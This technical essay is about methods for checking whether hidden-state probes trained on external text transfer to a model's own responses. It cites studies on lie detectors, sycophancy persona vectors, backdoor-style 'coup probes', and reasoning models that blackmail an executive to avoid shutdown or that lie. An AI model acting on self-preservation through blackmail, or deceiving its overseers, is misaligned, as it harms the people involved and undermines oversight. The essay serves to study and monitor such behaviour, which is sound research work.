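*The Assistant Axis* (2026) provides independent evidence that models' own conversations produce such shifts. It defines a direction in the hidden states that runs from other roles, such as a hermit or a ghost, towards the default assistant. Three models each held conversations of up to 15 turns with another model that played the user. Their states stayed near the assistant end in conversations about coding or writing, but drifted away in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. The latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the next reply's position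 along this direction, although some of that may be because the message shows which kind of conversation it is. Because the axis doesn't measure factuality, these results support the general idea of a shift driven by content but don't confirm the flip that Lampinen and colleagues found.

### Why the results differ

Lampinen and colleagues kept Gemma as the reader and changed who had written the assistant's turns, while the subject and the user's messages stayed nearly the same. In the closest equivalent from the MIT study, Qwen3 read OLMo3's descriptions, but the content changed along with the writer. A shift that follows content would survive in the first case and could easily change in the second, so the two results don't conflict.

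The DeepMind study has a rough counterpart to the MIT study's other comparison, in which the text stays the same and the model changes. On the same two scripts, Gemma 3 12B showed a somewhat weaker flip than the 27B model, and Gemma 3 4B showed little change. The smaller model may just be worse at using a long context, as Lampinen and colleagues note. Either way, both studies support the view that a pattern depends on the text and on the model that processes it, but neither provides evidence that the model must also have generated the text. It is still conjecture that the Qwen3 phases come from training on particular stock phrases, or that factual conflict weakens them.

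Another possible explanation is that one study followed a single direction while the other measured the whole arrangement of states. These measures can disagree. If every state were reflected so that factual and non-factual answers swapped sides, the margin would change sign but CKA would stay the same. The arrangement of scenes could also change a great deal while answers kept their order along one direction. Neither study applied both measures to the same text, so this remains only a possibility.

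Other evidence suggests that single directions don't always survive forcing better than overall geometry. As a control, Asvin G. and Lindsey replaced Llama's assistant turns with turns from Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct. The directions for surprise and entropy differed nearly as much between Llama's own turns and Qwen's as they had between web text and chat in the original comparison. Gemma's factuality direction, in contrast, still worked for general questions after long scripts by other writers. Whether a direction survives seems to depend on what it represents, but the Qwen model is much smaller than Llama, so the quality of its text may also have affected the result.

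The difference in length may explain little, since the opposite-day prompt has only about 75 words, fewer than most 128-token descriptions, and still reversed the first version of the factuality probe. Length can affect the states, however. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) found that in Gemma 2 27B, the path of hidden states from one token to the next becomes straighter in the middle layers on natural text, and much more so after a long context. Shuffling the words weakened the effect. The model was only reading supplied text, so a pattern across a sequence can arise without the model writing any of it.

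How often each study took measurements may matter more than length. The MIT researchers measured alignment at every token, a scale at which a phase may last only a few words. Lampinen and colleagues measured factuality on one-word answers between turns, so they would have missed the difference if Gemma's states went through different short phases on its own replies and on someone else's.

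## How can researchers check that a result transfers?

Some checks need only the data already collected and a few minutes of computing. Others need new responses, new labels or a repeat of the main experiment.

### Replaying the model's own tokens

The quickest check confirms that the recording works. A researcher logs the hidden states while the model generates a few dozen responses, then feeds the same token IDs back in the same context and compares the two sets of states position by position. Saving the states at every step slows generation, but a small sample is enough. *From Prerequisites to Predictions* logged GPT-2's states this way for 45 prompts, with 60 generated tokens each, and reports that a run took about five minutes on a computer without a GPU.

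Rounding makes small differences likely, but they matter only if they affect the measurement. If a probe's scores differ by 2 between conditions and a replay changes them by 0.01, the researcher can ignore the rounding. The location of a larger difference helps identify its cause. If each logged state matches the replayed state one position later, the index is off by one. A difference that begins partway through a response suggests a changed token, and one present from the first token suggests a different context or missing steering. When an engine doesn't expose its states, comparing the log-probabilities of the generated tokens will catch most of the same errors.

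A successful replay doesn't show whether results from external responses transfer to the model's own generations. The pipeline records hidden states just as accurately on text someone else wrote, however much that text differs from the model's own.

### Matching for surprise

Researchers should report the distribution of surprise for each source and each class, including the median and a high percentile, because a single edited word may barely change an average.

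Researchers can then compare the model's own responses with external ones that have similar surprise. Suppose the average projection onto some direction is 1.0 for low-surprise responses and 2.0 for high-surprise ones, whoever wrote them. If 90% of the model's own responses and 30% of the external ones have low surprise, the overall averages are 1.1 and 1.7. The difference of 0.6 disappears when responses with the same level of surprise are compared, so it comes entirely from surprise. To test a probe in a similar way, researchers can use surprise alone as a detector. If that works as well as the probe, the probe may have learned only to detect surprise.

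In this example, matching on surprise limits the low-surprise comparison to 30% of the external responses. Those responses are unusual, so the result may not hold for the rest. Equal surprise also doesn't make two sources equivalent, since Ardoin and colleagues' classifiers could identify a text's source from hidden states when it could not be identified from perplexity.

For short answers, a researcher can estimate how likely the model is to give each one by sampling. A LessWrong post on training models to admit mistakes, *off policy honesty training generalizes better than on*, asks the model each question ten times to estimate its distribution of answers. It compares training on the model's own mistakes with training on wrong answers the model never gives, keeping the question, format and phrasing the same. This design would also suit a study of hidden states, but ten samples give only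 a rough estimate. An answer missing from all ten could still have a probability of up to 26%, at 95% confidence. A teacher-forced pass gives the probability of a particular wording directly.

### Subtracting the model's own response

Some prompts lead to high projections whoever answers them. *Persona Vectors* (Chen and colleagues, 2025), which studies directions for traits such as sycophancy, corrects for this by comparing each supplied response with the model's own response to the same prompt. The purpose is to predict, before any fine-tuning, which datasets will strengthen a trait. If $\bar h(c_i, r_i)$ is the average state over the tokens of supplied response $r_i$, $y_i$ is the model's own response, and $\hat v$ is a unit vector along the trait direction, the projection difference is

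$$\Delta P = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\bar h(c_i, r_i) - \bar h(c_i, y_i)\big]\cdot \hat v.$$

The raw projection is the first term alone. Suppose a set of medical answers has a raw projection of 1.5, and the model's own answers to the same questions have 1.4. Suppose also that a set of coding answers has 0.9, and the model's own have 0.2. The raw projection is higher for the medical set, but the projection difference is higher for the coding set (0.7, against 0.1 for the medical set). If both datasets answered the same prompts, the subtracted term would be the same for both, so the two measures would always rank them in the same order.

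*Concept Influence* (2026) tested projection difference as a way to filter training data that gives models bad traits. For sycophancy in Qwen2.5-7B, it was the best method on two datasets, one of opinions and one of medical answers. The suggested reason is that about 5% of the model's responses were sycophantic before fine-tuning, so a filter had to find examples that would increase the trait. In Llama-3.1-8B, a more efficient vector-based filter worked well on the same two datasets, so the advantage may not extend to other models. These experiments measured behaviour after fine-tuning and didn't test whether a probe transfers.

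The subtraction removes the effect of the prompt but leaves every difference between the two responses, including their length, style and how likely each is under the model. One sampled response is also a noisy baseline, so averaging over several helps.

### Crossing writers with readers

A difference between a model's states on its own text and on another model's could come from the text itself. Having each model read both texts helps to separate the two explanations, as in the experiments by Asvin G. and Lindsey and by the MIT group. Suppose two models have these average projections:

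| | Model A reads | Model B reads |
|---|---|---|
| Text by A | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| Text by B | 1.1 | 1.4 |

Model A alone suggests that reading one's own text raises the projection by 0.7, and model B alone suggests 0.1. To combine them, let the projection for writer $w$ and reader $r$ be

$$m_{wr} = \mu + t_w + s_r + d\,[w=r],$$

where $\mu$ is a constant, $t_w$ is the effect of the text, $s_r$ is the effect of the reader, and $d$ applies only when the writer and reader are the same model. The average on own text is $(1.8+1.4)/2 = 1.6$, and the average on the other model's text is $(1.1+1.3)/2 = 1.2$. Each average includes both texts and both readers once, so those effects cancel and leave an ownership difference $d$ of 0.4. A's text also has a projection 0.3 higher than B's, averaged over both readers. This adds to the difference in model A ($0.4+0.3$) and reduces it in model B ($0.4-0.3$).

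The effects cancel only if a text shifts the projections in both models by the same amount, but those projections may be on different scales. If B's numbers were twice as large, the same calculation would give 0.45. Researchers can reduce this problem by dividing each model's projections by their standard deviation on a common set of neutral texts.

Even with comparable scales, the 0.4 includes an effect of familiarity. Model A's own text is usually less surprising to A and closer to the style A learned in training, and the same is true of B and its text. Both advantages occur only when the writer and reader match, so the calculation can't separate them from any further effect of authorship. Asvin G. and Lindsey found signs of both when they gave the models personas. When all five models played a pirate, or all played a scientist, each still had the lowest entropy on its own text. But when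 they varied the personas under which a single model wrote and read, its entropy was lowest when it did both as the default Assistant. They suggest that entropy falls both when a text is more likely and when the model has had more training on that kind of text.

Repeating the comparison on texts matched for surprise would show how much of the ownership difference depends on surprise. If the difference fell from 0.4 to 0.1, most of it would come from surprise. Text from a third writer, such as a model fine-tuned from the same base as A, could help separate the effect of shared style from that of authorship.

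### Comparing runs that contain different words

A researcher can compare two models' states token by token when the models have the same tokeniser and read the same text, but not when the texts were generated separately, even with the same prompts and settings.

*From Prerequisites to Predictions* has this problem. The study compared token embeddings with hidden states, using 15 prompts for each of three supposed types of hallucination, but it took the embeddings from one set of generated texts and the hidden states from another. The twentieth token might be "deposits" in one text and a comma in the other, so a difference at that position could reflect the different words as well as the different kinds of vector. The study acknowledges this by describing its results as comparisons between runs and "not paired per-token contrasts". It could have used one set of texts for both, because an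 embedding depends only on the token ID. More generally, replaying one run's tokens under the second condition gives a matched pair at every position.

Even matched tokens aren't independent, since all the tokens in a response share the same prompt and much of the same text. If $n$ tokens come in groups of $m$ with an average correlation of $\rho$ within each group, they carry about as much information as $n/(1+(m-1)\rho)$ independent ones. The GPT-2 study had about 900 tokens per condition, in groups of 60. If the correlation were 0.3, for example, those tokens would be equivalent to about 48 independent ones.

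The study repeated its experiments 20 times with new random seeds. For hidden states, tests that treated each token as independent were significant 4 to 16 times as often as tests on prompt averages. In the most extreme comparison, they were significant in 80% of runs, while tests on prompt averages were significant in 5%, the rate expected by chance. Researchers should therefore average within each response and treat the prompt as the unit of analysis.

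### Testing on the model's own responses

To test a probe directly, researchers need labelled responses generated by the model under study. These should come from the task, context and decoding settings that the claim concerns, and no prompt should appear in both the training and test data. Researchers should also keep the probe's original threshold, because choosing a new one on the test responses would hide a shift in the probe's scores.

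Researchers can miss real losses if they test on too few responses. With 50 positive and 50 negative responses, an AUROC of 0.85 has a standard error of about 0.04, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.77 to 0.93. That is too wide to detect gaps as small as those Obeso and colleagues found between writers. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 would take about 760 responses of each kind. Comparing two probes on the same responses takes fewer because much of the error cancels.

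A good result is evidence only for the task tested. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 labelled examples from open-weight models in 12 settings that pressured them to lie, then fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to answer whether they had lied. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 for the kinds of lie in the training data but stayed at 0.70 to 0.75 for other kinds. These detectors answer a question about a transcript, so the numbers may not apply to probes on hidden states. But they suggest that training on a model's own lies doesn't make up for kinds of lie missing from the training data.

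### Adding the model's own examples

When a probe does worse on the model's own responses, researchers can use a learning curve to see how many of those responses the probe needs in its training set. A LessWrong post, *testing few shot coup probes*, describes such an experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The prompt told the model to answer trivia questions and to add a fixed hostile sentence if the question contained a trigger phrase. The experimenter made the external examples by taking normal answers to questions without the trigger and adding the sentence by hand. The training set had 626 examples, half of them normal answers. The experimenter replaced up to 30 external examples with the model's own triggered answers, keeping the total the same so that extra data couldn't explain an improvement.

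A few of the model's own examples improved the probe modestly whenever it wasn't already perfect. In one case, the probe used only the average state over the first five tokens. When trained on five normal and five triggered answers from the model, it beat a probe trained on 313 normal answers, 308 external examples and the same five triggered answers. The causal mask probably explains why the external examples did harm. The sentence added to them comes at the end, so it can't affect the states of the first five tokens. At those tokens, the external examples have the same kind of states as normal answers but the opposite label. When states were averaged over the whole response, the probe could detect the added sentence, so it needed none of the model's own examples.

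The gains are also hard to interpret because the trigger appeared in the prompt of every positive example the model wrote itself, and in no other prompt. The probe could have improved by detecting the trigger. Adding a harmless marker phrase to some normal questions, or adding the same number of new external examples, would give a better comparison. If those changes helped as much as the model's own examples did, authorship would not explain the gain.

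Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, gives a way to summarise such curves. If $L$ is the starting score, $U$ the level the curve approaches, and $k$ its steepness, the score after $n$ examples is

$$A(n) = L + \frac{U-L}{1+(n/m)^{-k}}.$$

$m$ is the number of examples that gives half the possible gain, $U-L$. For probes on Gemma 3 27B, the median $m$ was 22 for detecting high-stakes situations, 22 for harmful replies, and 164 for detecting whether a reply followed the user's instruction. When the training and test examples were of the same kind, all three medians were between 7 and 11. The median for instructions was higher mostly because examples of some kinds of failure didn't help the probe recognise other kinds.

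Other language models wrote Checkervarty's examples, so these numbers don't measure the benefit of using a model's own text. They show that a curve can stay flat because the added examples are all alike. Thirty of the model's own responses spread over the task are more useful than thirty of one kind. Researchers also need to repeat the random draws, because even with eight draws per size, the gain from one size to the next had a standard error of 0.005 to 0.01.

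### Intervening while the model writes

Steering along a direction can change the next-token probabilities on forced text but have a different effect when the model writes freely. Steering changes the hidden states while the forced text stays fixed, but during generation it can also change the words, which then affect all later states.

*Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) separates the effect of steered words from the effect of the hidden states stored with them. OLMo-2-32B wrote descriptions of different zones and later chose between them. While it described one zone, the researchers steered its hidden states along a direction for positive or negative feeling. The steered words alone affected the later choice, and the stored states had an additional effect. Because that additional effect might have depended on unusual features of the steered text, the researchers also had the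 model write all the descriptions without steering, then steered it only while computing the cache for them. They report corresponding effects of the hidden states in six other models. A researcher who has steered a model only on forced text could complete this design by steering during generation and then replaying the resulting words without steering.

Inserted text needs a similar test. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied reasoning models in a whistleblowing scenario and one where the model could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. They inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concern and similar thoughts into the model's reasoning, mainly at the five positions where the choice of sentence had most affected the outcome. These sentences were written by hand, taken from other models, or taken from the same model's reasoning in other contexts.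 For comparison, they resampled by having the model continue from the insertion point many times and keeping sentences with the intended meaning, as judged by an embedding model.

The resampled sentences reduced blackmail and whistleblowing by up to 100%, while the effects of the others clustered near zero. The table shows how the reasoning changed right after each insertion, including in a further test on math problems.

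| Source of the sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: plan changed | Whistleblowing: no effect | Whistleblowing: plan changed | Maths: no effect | Maths: plan changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 25.7% | 70.5% | 24.2% | 49.9% |
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 64.7% | 14.0% | 78.5% | 9.2% | 64.7% |
| Same model, other context | 27.6% | 62.0% | 17.8% | 77.8% | 22.5% | 48.6% |
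| Resampled | 11.4% | 67.4% | 7.1% | 87.4% | 32.3% | 55.1% |

In the blackmail scenario, resampled sentences changed the immediate plan only slightly more often than handwritten ones, which is surprising given the much larger effect on the outcome. In mathematics, resampled sentences were the most likely to have no effect. Macar and colleagues suggest that mathematical corrections depend less on context. Resampled sentences may also owe part of their advantage in the other scenarios to being more relevant to the preceding text. One example is "However, that's speculative", which responds to the plan just proposed, while a typical handwritten sentence is a general question about whether this is really the right approach.

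They also gave an agent access to the model's token probabilities and had it build sentences. These sentences still had less effect than resampled ones, so making an edit more likely may not make it equivalent to the model's own words. All these experiments measured text and decisions, so they don't show how far the hidden states differed.

Deleting a sentence may not remove its idea, because the model may express it again later. Macar and colleagues therefore resampled repeatedly until the idea stopped reappearing. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four rounds, and removing them barely changed the model's decision to blackmail. A simpler measure that ignored such repetition had given all types of sentence roughly equal importance. The repeated method takes a lot of computation, because even before any repeated removal, a chain of 50 sentences needs 5,000 continuations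 at 100 per sentence.

### When the behaviour is too rare to sample

If a model tells a particular lie once in 10,000 responses, reweighting long external responses rarely works, but resampling from partway through one of the model's own responses can help. Suppose one response in 100 reaches a point where the model considers the lie, and one in 100 continuations from that point contains it. Finding such a point and sampling from it then takes about 200 generations per lie instead of 10,000. The model still generates all of the text in its original context. But lies sampled from the same starting point are closely related, so the researcher needs many starting points.

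A more common solution is to induce the behaviour with a prompt, such as an instruction to lie. However, every token of the response can attend to that prompt, so the prompt can affect the hidden states separately from the decision to lie.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) isolates this effect of the prompt. The researchers generated one response under a neutral system prompt, then fed it back to the model under two other system prompts that described the speaker differently. They note that any difference in the states shows what the model encodes about the speaker, but not that the model would act on it. The same procedure can serve as a control for induced lies. If a probe classifies a neutral, honest response as a lie when the inducing prompt comes before it, the probe is detecting the prompt.

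Removing the prompt afterwards doesn't fully solve the problem, because a response written under an inducing prompt can stay unusual without it. Macar and colleagues gave a reasoning model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer. They selected chains of reasoning that reached that answer without mentioning the hint, then placed increasingly long parts of them after the same question with no hint. The model chose the hinted answer more often as they transferred more of the reasoning, which shows that the text still carried the hint's influence.

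An inducing prompt may also fail to produce the intended behaviour. *From Prerequisites to Predictions* had no labels to confirm that its prompts caused the intended types of hallucination. Hopkins and colleagues checked by asking each question in a neutral setting and comparing the answers. They then had GPT-5 review the possible lies, which changed about 25% of the labels. They also warn that a role-play prompt may change what the model believes, in which case a detector could learn to recognise the change of context. Even a few spontaneous cases are therefore a valuable test, though a probe that detects all ten of ten spontaneous cases could still miss up to 26% of such cases in general.

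### A reporting checklist

- The model version, the full context, and the decoding settings, for both generation and the forced pass, and whether the researcher saved the token IDs.
- The writer of each response and the context in which it was written, broken down by class.
- The layer and token position, and whether each state comes before or after the token in question.
- The difference between logged and replayed states on a sample of the model's own responses.
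- The distribution of surprise for each source and class, and how well surprise alone separates the classes.
- The result on held-out own responses from the same task, with an interval calculated over prompts.
- The gain from adding own examples, compared with the gain from adding as many new external ones.
- For causal claims, the strength of the intervention and its effect during free generation.
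- For induced behaviour, the inducing prompt and the probe's scores on neutral responses under it.
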